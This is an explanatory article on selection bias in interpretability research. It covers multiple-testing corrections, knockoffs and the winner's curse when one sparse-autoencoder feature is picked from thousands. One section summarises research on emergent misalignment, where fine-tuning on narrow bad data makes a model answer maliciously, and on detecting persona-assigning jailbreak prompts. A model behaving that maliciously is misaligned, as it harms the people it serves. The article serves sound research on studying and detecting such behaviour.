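# Choosing one interpretability feature from many: selection bias, second candidates and pre-specification

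## How an interpretability candidate comes to be chosen

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains a neural network's behaviour by studying the numbers inside the network. A typical study starts with a behaviour, such as flattery or refusal, and looks for an internal part that produces it. Current methods offer thousands or even millions of parts to choose from, so researchers score and rank them all, then examine the few at the top. They usually name one of these and make it the subject of the paper. Choosing the top scorers from so many parts leads to two statistical errors. Some of the chosen parts have no real effect, and those that do have one tend to look stronger than they are.

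### Activations, directions and features

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, the model has a list of numbers, often several thousand long, for each token. This list is the activation at that layer and token position. It is a point in a space with one dimension for each number, and a direction is a vector in that space. Researchers can measure how far an activation extends along a direction and can also push it further that way.

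Single numbers in an activation seldom match a concept that a person would recognise. Researchers therefore train a second network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. In its standard form the SAE turns an activation x into feature activations h = ReLU(W_E x + b_E), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and then rebuilds the original as x̂ = W_D h + b_D. Training minimises

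‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

The first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises using many features at once. A feature is one unit i of this network together with its direction d_i, a column of W_D (many papers call this a "latent"). On any given token, nearly all features are zero. Training does not assign features to concepts such as flattery or refusal, so people have to work out afterwards what each feature represents, if anything.

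To steer with a feature, researchers add a multiple of its direction while the model is running, x′ = x + αd_i, and observe the output. Zero-ablation subtracts the feature's whole contribution, x′ = x − h_i d_i, while mean-ablation sets the feature to its average level h̄_i, so that x′ = x − (h_i − h̄_i)d_i. Steering shows whether adding the direction produces the behaviour, even where the feature is normally inactive. Zero-ablation can only show whether the model relies on the feature where it is already active, because it changes nothing when h_i = 0.

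### From a list to a name

Suppose researchers are studying how a model expresses uncertainty, for example by writing that it is not sure of a date. They collect some prompts on which the model hedges and some on which it does not. They record the activations at one layer, pass them through an SAE, compute a score for every feature and rank the features by it. For each feature near the top, they read the texts on which it is most active, often with a language model drafting a one-line description. A feature whose texts fit the behaviour becomes the primary candidate, on which the main claim depends. The researchers give it a name such as the "uncertainty feature" and report how the model's answers change when they steer with it or ablate it.

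Which candidate is chosen depends heavily on the score used to rank features. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, call a score observational if it depends only on the activations and outputs that occur on the prompts as they stand. The simplest such score is the difference in mean activation, Δ_i, the average of feature i's activation, h_i, on prompts with the behaviour minus its average on prompts without. A correlation measures how closely h_i and the behaviour rise and fall together, from −1 to 1. A probe weight is the coefficient on feature i in a probe, a simple and usually linear model that predicts the behaviour from activations.

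For a yes-or-no behaviour, and a least-squares probe on one feature at a time, these three scores are rescalings of one another. If a share q of the prompts show the behaviour and s_i is the standard deviation of the feature's activation, then

correlation = Δ_i √(q(1−q)) / s_i

probe weight = Δ_i q(1−q) / s_i²

The scores always agree in sign, but they can rank features differently because they divide by different powers of s_i. For example, when q = ½, a feature with Δ = 2 and s = 4 has a larger difference in means than one with Δ = 0.5 and s = 0.6, but the second feature has a higher correlation (0.42 compared with 0.25) and a probe weight more than ten times as large.

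An interventional score comes from changing the activations and recording what happens. The measured steering effect is the rate of the behaviour with the direction added minus the rate without it. It is the most direct score but takes the most work, since every feature needs its own batch of generated and graded answers. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) describe a variant that takes less work. They amplify one feature and record how much the probabilities of the most likely next tokens change, which requires two passes through the model and no full answers.

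Attribution is cheaper still. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, score each feature by

δ_i = −(g · d_i)((a − ā) · d_i)

where a is the activation, ā its average over many prompts, and g the gradient of the model's loss on a given completion (the loss is high when the model finds the completion improbable). The formula estimates how much the loss would rise if someone mean-ablated the direction. One gradient serves for all features, and nobody has to carry out the ablations. The estimate is good only where the gradient stays roughly constant between a and ā.

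Observational scores do not necessarily predict the effect of an intervention, so many studies use them only to shortlist candidates, then choose among them by steering.

### The toxic persona feature

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) applied the whole selection procedure to a very large list of features. They were looking for the features of GPT-4o responsible for emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, makes it malicious on unrelated questions.

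The researchers trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on the model's middle layer. They prompted the model with 44 questions that might bring out misaligned answers, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. For each feature, they averaged the activation over all tokens of the prompts except the system message. They then calculated how much this average increased after the fine-tuning that made the model misaligned. They ranked the features by this increase, averaged over nine misaligned models. This score is a difference in mean activation between two versions of a model rather than two groups of prompts. They labeled each feature by its rank, so #10 has the tenth-largest increase.

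Wang and colleagues then steered with each of the top 1,000 features at the same strength, 0.4 times the typical size of an activation at that layer, and used a GPT-4o grader to score the answers for misalignment. They kept the 40 features with the strongest effect and tried each at 15 strengths, from 0.05 to 0.75. For each feature, they used the misalignment score at the highest strength that left no more than 10% of the answers incoherent. Ten features remained. The strongest was #10, and the rest of the top four were #89, #31 and #55. None of the nine features that ranked above #10 by activation was among the final ten.

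Wang and colleagues named #10 the "toxic persona" feature by reading examples. In the pre-training documents, it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and the steered model answered like a comic-book villain. Several of the other features had to do with sarcasm.

They then steered the misaligned models with a negative multiple of #10's direction, which reduced misalignment. The change in the feature's activation also separated all the misaligned models in their collection from all the aligned ones. Next, they took 15,000 jailbreak prompts (prompts written to get around a model's safety training) and 15,000 harmless ones, and used the feature's peak activation to pick out the jailbreaks that assign the model a transgressive persona. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, this scored 0.96 against harmless prompts and 0.93 against other kinds of jailbreak.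 In models fine-tuned on mixtures of good and bad data, the feature's activation had already risen substantially at 5% bad data, when the misalignment score was still zero.

The headline steering result comes from the same 44 questions that had already been used to rank the features, filter them and set their strengths. The results on the jailbreak prompts are better evidence because those prompts were not used in any of these steps, but they support the name "persona" and are not a second measurement of the steering effect.

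Dupre la Tour and Mossing, who both worked on the original study, say it used two stages because steering with every feature would have taken too much computing. They also point out that a feature with a strong influence on the behaviour but a small change in activation may never be tested. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, a post of December 2025, used the same kind of ranking but steered with the 1,000 features whose activation had fallen most. Steering with one of them, #−1, brought all the misaligned models below 1% misalignment. Like the feature picked out in the original study, this feature was given a name, the "assistant persona".

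Researchers can also rely more on reading feature descriptions to choose candidates than OpenAI did. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the search on four open-weight models. In each of three fine-tuning domains, they took the 200 features with the largest increase and the 200 with the largest decrease. Most of these had no evident connection with alignment. They used the descriptions to pick about 30 features per model for steering, giving priority to themes that earlier papers had reported, such as jailbreaks and sarcasm. This is a sensible use of prior knowledge, but it adds a second round of selection that readers can't reconstruct from a score, as they could the first.

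### Choices that multiply the candidates

The length of the list understates how many results a study had to choose from, because every score depends on settings that somebody picked.

The layer is one of them, since each layer has its own activations and usually its own SAE, so a second layer means a second list. Vetter and colleagues examined two or three layers in each model. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026), which tests how well several interpretability methods uncover behaviours planted in small models, also reports the best result from two or three layers. Token position is another. Wang and colleagues averaged over nearly the whole prompt, whereas Guo and colleagues fit their single-feature probes at the final token only, where a feature that was active earlier in the prompt may be zero.

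Testing a feature at several steering strengths creates several versions of it to choose from. The OpenAI sweep had 15 versions per feature, and Wang, Hu and colleagues tested six. Vetter and colleagues tried additional strengths for features that looked promising, which gave those features more chances to score high.

Changing the prompts can reorder the list. When Wang and colleagues recomputed their ranking on the fine-tuning examples instead of the 44 questions, the toxic persona feature (#10) dropped from 10th to 58th, behind two of the sarcasm features, at 45th and 47th. The outcome measure also matters. On a broader set of 179 prompts, steering with #10 led to more recommendations of illegal acts but no more factual errors, while steering with #31, a sarcasm feature, could produce factual errors. A team trying to explain wrong answers might well have chosen #31 instead.

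Each added choice of setting multiplies the number of results to look through. Three layers of 1,000 features each, two token positions, six strengths, two prompt sets and two outcome measures give 144,000 results. Many of them are near-duplicates, since steering at strength 0.40 does much the same as steering at 0.45, so there are far fewer than 144,000 independent chances of a striking result, but still more than 1,000. A reader who sees only the final settings cannot tell how many others the researchers tried.

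### The running example

The calculations from here on use an invented study with none of these complications. The researchers test 1,000 features at one layer, using one steering strength. They measure one outcome, the rate at which the model expresses uncertainty, which is near one half without steering. For each feature, they steer the model on 50 prompts, run it without steering on another 50, and subtract the second rate from the first. They draw new prompts for every feature, so the chance errors in different measurements are independent. A grader gives each answer 1 if it expresses uncertainty and 0 if it does not, with ½ for the rare borderline case.

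Fifty answers are a small sample, and another fifty would give a somewhat different rate. The standard error puts a number on this: it is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value, meaning the value that an unlimited supply of prompts would give. A rate near one half, estimated from 50 answers, has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 / 50 = 0.005. The variances of the two rates add up to 0.01, and the square root of that is a standard error of 0.10 for each measured effect. (For a steered rate far from one half it would be slightly smaller; the example keeps 0.10 throughout.)

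The true effects are much smaller than the noise. They follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 0.05, so about two thirds of the features change the rate by less than five percentage points in either direction, and about 95% by less than ten. Real researchers would see only the 1,000 measured effects, with the top feature at +0.36 and the second at +0.33. An effect of +0.36 could mean 43 uncertain answers out of 50 with steering and 25 out of 50 without.

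Researchers usually judge such a number against a null hypothesis, the assumption that there is no effect. Here, the null hypothesis is that steering with the feature does not change the rate of expressed uncertainty. The p-value is the probability of measuring an effect at least as far from zero as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. It is often mistaken for the probability that the null hypothesis is true. A p-value below 0.05 is commonly called statistically significant. The top feature's effect is 0.36 / 0.10 = 3.6 standard errors from zero, which gives a p-value of about 0.0003. The second feature's effect is 3.3 standard errors from zero, which gives a p-value of about 0.001. Each p-value would be correct if the study had measured only that feature.

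## False positives when many features are tested

In the running example, the researchers picked the top feature after looking at 1,000 measurements. With that many, chance alone will produce a few that look impressive.

### How the risk grows with the number of tests

A false positive is a test result that indicates an effect where none exists. Suppose researchers run m tests, each with significance threshold α, on features that all have no effect. Each test has probability α of giving a false positive and 1 − α of not giving one. If the tests are independent, these probabilities multiply, so the chance that all m tests avoid a false positive is (1 − α)^m. The chance of at least one is therefore

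1 − (1 − α)^m

With the usual threshold of 0.05, this gives:

| Tests (m) | Chance of at least one false positive | Expected number of false positives (αm) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.05 |
| 2 | 9.75% | 0.1 |
| 10 | 40% | 0.5 |
| 100 | 99.4% | 5 |
| 1,000 | over 99.99% | 50 |

The formula can also be applied to the top feature, whose p-value is 0.00032 to two figures. With α = 0.00032 and m = 1,000, the result is 27%. If steering had no effect with any of the 1,000 features, more than a quarter of such studies would still have a feature at least 3.6 standard errors from zero.

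A well-known demonstration of this problem comes from brain imaging. A functional MRI scanner tracks changes in blood oxygen across thousands of small cubes of tissue, called voxels, and researchers test each voxel for a response. In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) scanned a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people in social situations and asking it what the people were feeling. Of 8,064 voxels, 16 showed a statistically significant response at a threshold of 0.001, and several of these formed a cluster in the brain cavity. Chance alone would produce about eight false positives at that threshold, and false positives tend to cluster because neighbouring voxels share noise. When the team corrected for the number of tests, no voxels remained significant, even with the permitted error rate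 raised to 0.25.

Many brain researchers relied on strict-sounding thresholds such as 0.001, together with a minimum cluster size, instead of correcting for multiple tests. In the journal version of the study, Bennett and colleagues cite simulations in which a threshold of 0.005 and a minimum of ten voxels produced "active" clusters in pure noise almost every time. They also found that the share of relevant 2008 articles that had corrected for multiple tests ranged from 60% to 75% across five journals.

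*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the mistake on purpose. Its authors gave BERT, an early language model, random weights, so that it had learned nothing. They ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and looked in each layer for directions that correlated with whether the review was positive. Some of the correlations had p-values below 0.05. The authors expect a correction to remove them, and they call this the easy case. Harder cases, in which an effect clearly exceeds chance but also appears in a random network, need a different kind of control.

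### Two error rates

Correcting for many tests means limiting an error rate over the whole family, the set of tests that the researchers consider together. Suppose R tests in the family come out positive, and V of those are false positives. The family-wise error rate is the probability that V is at least 1. Benjamini and Hochberg (1995) proposed the false discovery rate as an alternative in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*. It is the expected value of V/R, where V/R counts as 0 if R is 0.

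If a study declares 20 features positive and one of them is a false positive, V/R is 5%, but the study still counts as a full error toward the family-wise error rate. The false discovery rate is never higher than the family-wise error rate. The two are equal when no feature in the family has an effect, because then every positive is false and V/R is 1 whenever there are any positives. A method that limits only the false discovery rate can therefore keep more results than one that limits the family-wise error rate.

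Benjamini and Hochberg say that the family-wise error rate matters when researchers pick a single winner, for instance one new treatment out of several that beat the standard one. They recommend the false discovery rate for screening, where a few false leads are tolerable but too many would waste follow-up work. Interpretability studies often both screen features to make a shortlist for steering and pick a winner by naming one of them "the uncertainty feature".

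### Three corrections applied to ten p-values

Suppose ten tests give p-values of 0.001, 0.004, 0.012, 0.018, 0.030, 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.70 and 0.90. Without any correction, five are below 0.05.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, here 0.05/10 = 0.005, and applies the result to every p-value. Only 0.001 and 0.004 remain significant. The tests don't have to be independent, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. Ten tests at 0.005 therefore have at most a 5% chance of producing any false positives.

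Holm (1979), in *A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure*, introduced a method that relaxes the threshold step by step without raising the family-wise error rate. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9, then 0.05/8, and so on, and rejects no more null hypotheses once one comparison fails. Here 0.001 passes at 0.005 and 0.004 passes at 0.0056, but 0.012 fails at 0.00625, so Holm's method keeps the same two results as Bonferroni. It would also have kept a third p-value of 0.006, which is above Bonferroni's fixed threshold of 0.005.

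The relaxation still keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5%. Suppose that k of the ten null hypotheses are true. By the Bonferroni argument, there is at least a 95% chance that all k of their p-values are above 0.05/k. In that case, when the method first reaches one of the k, at least k tests remain, so the threshold is no higher than 0.05/k. The p-value is above the threshold, and the method stops without rejecting a true null hypothesis.

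The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the false discovery rate. For ten tests and a limit of 5%, it sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the i-th with a threshold of 0.05 × i/10. It keeps the last result in the list whose p-value is at or below its threshold, and every result before it.

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
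|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.0050 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.0056 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.0063 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.005 | 0.0071 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.030 | 0.005 | 0.0083 | 0.025 |

The other five p-values are 0.20 or more, above every threshold. The fourth p-value is the last to pass, so Benjamini–Hochberg keeps four results. It would also keep four if the third p-value were 0.016, slightly above its threshold, because the fourth would still pass.

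The procedure uses the highest threshold at which the estimated share of false positives among passing results is at most 5%. Ten tests at a threshold t produce at most 10t false positives on average. At t = 0.018 that is 0.18, and four results pass, so the estimated share is 0.18/4 = 4.5%. At t = 0.030, five results pass and the estimate is 0.30/5 = 6%, which is above the limit.

### The top feature after correction

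With 1,000 features, the Bonferroni correction requires a p-value of at most 0.05/1,000 = 0.00005. The top feature's p-value of about 0.0003 is more than six times that threshold. The feature would pass only if its measured effect were at least 4.06 standard errors from zero, or about 0.41 instead of 0.36. Holm's method starts with the same threshold, so no feature passes that test either.

Benjamini–Hochberg could keep the top feature only if enough features had small p-values, such as seven at or below 0.00035 or twenty at or below 0.001. Given the noise and true effects in the example, the expected number is between one and two for the lower threshold and about three for the higher one, so the study would almost certainly select no features.

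Features can still have effects when the list is empty. In the example, hardly any true effect is exactly zero, so rejecting a null hypothesis is almost never a false positive in the strict sense. Real networks may be similar, since adding any direction to the activations probably changes the output at least slightly. Bonferroni is still useful then because it also limits the chance of getting the sign of an effect wrong. It does not correct the estimated effect sizes, which selection inflates even for features that pass.

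This protection against false positives makes real effects much easier to miss. A feature that truly raises the rate of expressed uncertainty by ten percentage points has only about a 0.1% chance of passing Bonferroni in this study. For an 80% chance, the researchers would need about 1,200 prompts with steering and 1,200 without for each feature, or 2.4 million answers in all. For the same chance, a single feature fixed in advance and tested at 0.05 would need about 390 of each. A study with a limited budget therefore usually does better to use the large search to choose a candidate, then run the formal test on new data.

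### What belongs in the family

Each of these corrections depends on the number of tests, so researchers have to decide what to count. Benjamini and Hochberg assume that the hypotheses are known in advance. In a feature search, it is reasonable to count every result that the researchers would have been willing to report as their finding. If they would have called a feature from another layer the "uncertainty feature" had it scored higher, that layer's features belong in the count, even if the paper never mentions them.

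Suppose the researchers in the example had searched three layers and six steering strengths, giving 18,000 results. If they had still used the threshold for 1,000 tests, the chance of at least one false positive could have reached 59% instead of 5%. The correct Bonferroni threshold is 0.0000028, which corresponds to 4.69 standard errors, compared with 4.06 for 1,000 tests. This raises the required effect only from 0.41 to 0.47, because chance errors become rare very quickly as their size increases.

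However, a study need not count everything it discards. In the toxic persona study, the family for a claim about steering starts with the 1,000 features that Wang and colleagues steered with, not the full 2.1 million. The first ranking used only activations, so it could not favour features whose steered answers later got lucky grades. Testing 15 strengths per finalist also adds less to the risk of a false positive than it might seem to, because the researchers used the coherence limit, not the misalignment score, to choose which strength counted. When researchers try further strengths only on features that look promising, as Vetter and colleagues did, the number of tests depends on the results, and none of the formulas above applies directly.

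Tests for separate claims can be corrected as separate families. Guo and colleagues selected features for eleven tasks and applied Benjamini–Hochberg within each task. This suits a reader interested in one task, but it does not limit errors across all eleven. If no feature were relevant to any task and the false discovery rate were set at 0.05, each task would have up to a 5% chance of returning at least one feature. If the eleven tasks were independent, the chance of at least one task returning a feature would be up to 43%.

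Researchers can also make the family smaller by deciding beforehand which hypotheses interest them. Holm counts this as an advantage of his method, which works for any set of tests. With only two candidates, they can divide the 0.05 between two tests instead of 1,000. They have to choose the candidates before seeing the results, because if they pick two from 1,000 measurements, they still need to correct for all 1,000.

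### When features are correlated

The formula 1 − (1 − α)^m assumes independent tests, but SAE features often overlap. Several may respond to nearly the same text, and their directions may be so similar that steering with any of them has much the same effect. If 1,000 features were identical and had identical measurements, testing them all would amount to one test, and the chance of a false positive at a threshold of 0.05 would be 5% without any correction.

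Bonferroni and Holm remain valid under any correlation, but they can be stricter than necessary. If the 1,000 features in the example consisted of 100 groups of ten near-duplicates, a threshold of about 0.05/100 = 0.0005 would be enough, and the top feature would pass. Bennett and colleagues object to using Bonferroni on brain scans for this reason. They used a method that estimates how smooth the image is and adjusts the threshold to match. Features have no such spatial layout, so researchers who want a less strict threshold have to estimate the effect of the correlations another way, such as by rerunning the search on shuffled labels.

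If the tests are independent, using the exact threshold instead of Bonferroni's makes almost no difference. For 1,000 tests, the exact threshold is 1 − 0.95^(1/1,000) = 0.0000513, and Bonferroni's is 0.00005.

Correlation can also come from the design of the study. Many researchers would run the unsteered model once and compare every feature with that run. If each rate comes from 50 answers, half the variance of every measured effect comes from the shared run, and any two measured effects have a correlation of 0.5. An unusually low rate in that run makes all the features look effective. As a result, most studies have no false positives and a few have dozens. The running example avoids this by running the unsteered model on new prompts for each feature.

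Benjamini and Hochberg proved their guarantee for independent tests, and statisticians later extended it to some forms of positive correlation. Under arbitrary correlation, the false discovery rate for m tests can be up to 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m times the target, or about 7.5 times the target for 1,000 tests.

### Knockoffs

In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) applied a method designed for correlated variables to SAE features. The method compares each feature with a knockoff, a synthetic copy that has the same statistical relationships with the other features but is generated without using the label. In this study, the label was whether a film review sentence was positive or negative.

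The model was Pythia-70M, a small language model, with an SAE of 32,768 features at one layer. The method requires more sentences than features, and Enkhbayar used 4,096 sentences, so he kept only the 512 features with the highest average activation. He generated a knockoff for each and fitted one regression that predicted the label from all 1,024 variables, with a penalty that pushes unhelpful coefficients to zero. Each feature's score was the size of its own coefficient minus the size of its knockoff's:

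W_j = |β_j| − |β̃_j|

A feature that tells the regression nothing new about the label is as likely to lose to its knockoff as to beat it. The number of features that lose by some margin t or more is therefore an estimate of how many useless features win by at least t. The procedure chooses the smallest t for which

(1 + number with W_j ≤ −t) / (number with W_j ≥ t) ≤ 0.1

where 0.1 is the target false discovery rate. The threshold came out at 0.158, and 129 features passed it. According to the formula, no more than 11 features can have lost by that margin, since 12 would have given 13/129, just over 0.1.

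Reducing the list to 512 does not undermine the test, because average activation does not depend on the labels. It does limit the findings to very active features, as Enkhbayar acknowledges. A feature that responds strongly to a rare kind of praise could easily have been among the 32,256 he left out.

The guarantee is conditional because the method relies on a Gaussian (bell-curve) approximation of the features' real distribution. Enkhbayar states this in the abstract, but the introduction describes the method as "making no assumptions about feature independence or normality". Activations in a standard SAE are far from Gaussian, since they are never negative and most are exactly zero. The feature with the third-highest score was active on only 5.2% of inputs, while a Gaussian knockoff of it would have nonzero values on practically all of them. Enkhbayar does not test how much this mismatch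 changes the error rate.

Even if the assumptions held, the result would not support the claim that Enkhbayar offers researchers, "at most 10% of our 129 discoveries are false positives". The guarantee limits the average share of false positives over many repetitions of the study, with new sentences and new knockoffs each time, so the share in any one list could be 2% or 30%. As Benjamini and Hochberg point out, no procedure can cap the share in every study, because when no feature has an effect, a list of even one feature is 100% false. The knockoffs are also random, and Enkhbayar used only one seed, so it is unclear how many of the 129 features would reappear with another.

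Enkhbayar also concludes that the 75% of features that did not pass "represent noise or spurious correlations". The test cannot establish this. As Holm explains, failing to reject a null hypothesis is not a discovery, because the test does not limit the chance of missing a real effect. Of the 383 features that did not pass, 203 beat their knockoffs and 180 did not. This nearly even split suggests that most of them add little to the other features in the regression. But a feature that adds little to the other 511 can still carry plenty of information about sentiment. If two features track sentiment equally well, each can look dispensable because the other is present.

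Enkhbayar reports that the average score of the selected features is 5.4 times the average size of the other scores, and presents this as evidence that the method separates signal from noise. Enkhbayar says that a ratio of 2 to 3 is usually considered meaningful. Some of that gap is automatic because the method selected features by their scores. Selecting the top quarter of random numbers drawn from a bell curve centered on zero would give a ratio of about 2.

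The rate for the whole list is of little help to someone who wants to name one feature. The top-scoring feature, number 8905, is probably a safer choice than one that barely passed, but we can't tell from the 10% how much safer. The procedure also couldn't have selected 8905 alone. Because the numerator of the fraction is always at least 1, the procedure has to select at least ten features or none at a target of 0.1.

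Being on the list also doesn't show that a feature influences the model's output, because the labels describe the sentences and nobody intervened on the model. Guo and colleagues, citing Enkhbayar, make this criticism of methods that control selection errors and give an example from their own study. For a task that included the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", 39 features passed Benjamini–Hochberg. Zero-ablating the top-ranked feature barely changed the probability that the model would continue with "Turkish", while ablating the one ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. They chose this example after their main analysis, so it shows that such a mismatch can happen but not how common it is.

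## Why the top-ranked feature's effect is overstated

A study can correctly find that a feature has an effect but report it at several times its true size. For example, steering with a feature might raise the rate of expressed uncertainty by seven percentage points, while the study that discovered the feature reports 36. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. The candidate with the best measurement tends to have a smaller true effect than the one measured. Corrections for multiple tests do not remove this error.

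### How choosing the maximum selects for luck

Each measurement in the running example is a sum of two parts:

measured effect = true effect + noise

The noise depends on which prompts the researchers happened to draw and which answers the model gave. For a feature chosen in advance, the noise averages zero, so the measurement is right on average. The top feature of 1,000 was chosen because it had the largest sum of true effect and noise, and the largest sum usually includes substantial positive noise. A feature with a large true effect but negative noise ranks lower, and nobody examines it.

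The effect is easiest to see when no feature does anything. The top measurement is then simply the largest of m draws of noise. For a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the average size of that largest draw is:

| Number of draws (m) | Expected maximum |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 |

With a standard error of 0.10, the best of 1,000 useless features would show an effect of about +0.32.

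In the running example, the true effects also vary, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The variances add, so the measured effects have a standard deviation of √(0.0025 + 0.01) = 0.112, and the expected top measurement is 3.24 × 0.112 = 0.36. The top feature's +0.36 is therefore the average top result for a study of this kind.

### How much of the measured effect is real

Let s be the standard deviation of the true effects and e the standard error of each measurement. If a feature has a measured effect of x, how likely is each possible true effect t? By Bayes' rule, the answer is proportional to how common t is among the features, multiplied by how likely the noise is to make up the difference, x − t:

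exp(−t² / 2s²) × exp(−(x − t)² / 2e²)

Multiplying out the squares and collecting the terms in t gives another bell curve. Its centre, the expected true effect, is

x × s² / (s² + e²)

and its variance is s²e² / (s² + e²). The fraction s² / (s² + e²) is the share of the variance in measured effects that is real. Multiplying by it is called shrinkage, because it pulls each measurement toward the average feature. Here that average is zero. If it were μ, the expected true effect would be μ plus the same fraction of x − μ.

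In the running example, the real share is 0.0025 / 0.0125 = 0.2. The top feature's expected true effect is 0.2 × 0.36, or about 0.07, and the other 0.29 is luck. The variance of 0.002 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.045, so the true effect probably lies between −0.02 and 0.16. There is about a 5% chance that steering with this feature makes the model express less uncertainty.

The usual 95% confidence interval around +0.36, 1.96 standard errors on either side, runs from 0.16 to 0.56. *Inference conditional on selection* (2026), a review of the statistical literature, explains that such an interval contains the true effect 95% of the time for a candidate fixed in advance, but less often for the candidate with the largest measurement. In the example, this interval has only about a 2% chance of containing the true effect.

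The shrinkage formula does not include the number of features because, once the spread of true effects is known, the measurements of the other 999 independent features provide no further information about the noise in this one. A larger search does increase the overstatement, because it produces a higher top measurement, of which 80% is still noise.

### First and second place are nearly tied

The second feature's measured effect is +0.33, which is 0.03 below the top feature's. Each measurement has a variance of 0.01, so their difference has a standard error of √0.02 = 0.14, about five times the gap. After shrinkage, the expected true effects are 0.072 for the top feature and 0.066 for the second, and the probability that the top feature's true effect is larger is 54%.

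About 25 of the 1,000 features would have measured effects within 0.14 of the top one. The top feature has only about a two-thirds chance of being truly stronger than even the feature in 25th place. If the researchers repeated the study with new prompts, the top feature would have less than a 1% chance of coming first again, and about 260 features would typically rank above it.

The top-ranked feature probably doesn't have the largest true effect. The largest of 1,000 true effects should be about 3.24 × 0.05 = 0.16. If its own measurement had no error, the feature with that effect would rank behind about 70 others. To reach +0.36, it would need noise of two standard errors in its favour.

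The winner's curse also affects features below first place. *Inference for Losers* (Andrews, Bowen and colleagues, 2022) shows that in a ranked table, estimates near the top tend to be too high and those near the bottom too low. In a list of steering effects, the bottom features are those that seem to suppress the behaviour most strongly, so a study that picks one of them exaggerates its effect in the same way.

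### The optimizer's curse

James Smith and Robert Winkler studied the same problem in decision analysis, where an analyst estimates the value of several options and recommends the one with the highest estimate. The recommended option tends to turn out worse than estimated, an effect they named the "optimizer's curse" in a 2006 paper. It only requires estimates that are right on average for each option, even if their errors are related or don't follow a bell curve.

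Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, gives a short proof, which works equally well for features. Compare the feature with the highest measured effect to the one with the highest true effect. The chosen feature's measured effect is at least as high as the truly best feature's measured effect, and its true effect is no higher than the truly best feature's true effect. Subtracting gives

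measured − true (chosen feature) ≥ measured − true (truly best feature)

Which feature is truly best does not depend on the noise, so the right-hand side averages zero. The left-hand side, the overstatement, therefore averages zero or more.

The overstatement is smaller when the features' measurement errors are positively correlated. If every feature has the same error, the error doesn't change which feature ranks first, so the top feature's measured effect is correct on average.

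Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2023), in *Inference on Winners*, developed corrected estimates and confidence intervals for the chosen option. They illustrate the problem with JOBSTART, a randomised trial of job training for high-school dropouts at 13 US sites in the 1980s. At the San Jose site, the programme raised earnings by more than $6,500 per person over two years. The effects at the other 12 sites were small and not statistically significant. When the Department of Labor tried to reproduce the San Jose programme at 12 new sites, the estimated effect was −$1,135.

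In simulations modelled on the trial, Andrews and colleagues found that the winning site's measured effect was too high about 85% of the time, and that ordinary 95% intervals contained the true effect only about 80% of the time. However, they concluded that the winner's curse alone could not account for the failed replication, because the San Jose estimate hardly changed when they applied their main corrections to the real results.

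### When a clear winner needs no correction

San Jose is a good example for researchers who object that their top candidate is too far ahead for luck to explain its lead. The objection is sound if the lead is large compared with the noise. Smith and Winkler simulated three options with equally spaced true values and measured the distance between neighbours in standard errors. Their original figures showed the overstatement vanishing too quickly as this distance grew, and they published new ones in Smith and Winkler (2007), *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*.

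| Distance between neighbours | Chance of choosing the best | Original overstatement | Corrected overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.00 | 0.07 |

The overstatements are also measured in standard errors. At a distance of 1, the chosen option's value is still overstated by half a standard error, more than twice what the 2006 paper reported. The calculation should subtract the chosen option's true value from the winning measurement, but the original figures match what you get by subtracting the best option's true value.

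The number of candidates close to the top one also matters. Zrnic and Fithian (2024), in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, constructed a confidence interval that takes this into account. It is almost the same as the ordinary interval when one candidate is far above the others, and widens to match an interval that allows for every candidate when they are all close. In the running example, the interval for the top feature runs from about −0.05 to 0.77, which gives no advantage over a Bonferroni correction.

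More data can make the correction unnecessary for the same features. With 5,000 prompts with steering and 5,000 without for each feature, the standard error would fall to 0.01. True differences between features would then account for 96% of the variance in measured effects, so the top measurement would need almost no shrinkage. The order of the top two could still be uncertain, since the two largest true effects would typically differ by only about 0.015, but either feature's effect would be close to its measured value.

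### How the corrections compare

Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, point out that researchers use "winner's curse" for two different gaps. The first is the winner's measured effect minus its own true effect, and the second is the winner's measured effect minus the best candidate's true effect. The gaps differ by the regret, which is the true effect lost by choosing the wrong candidate.

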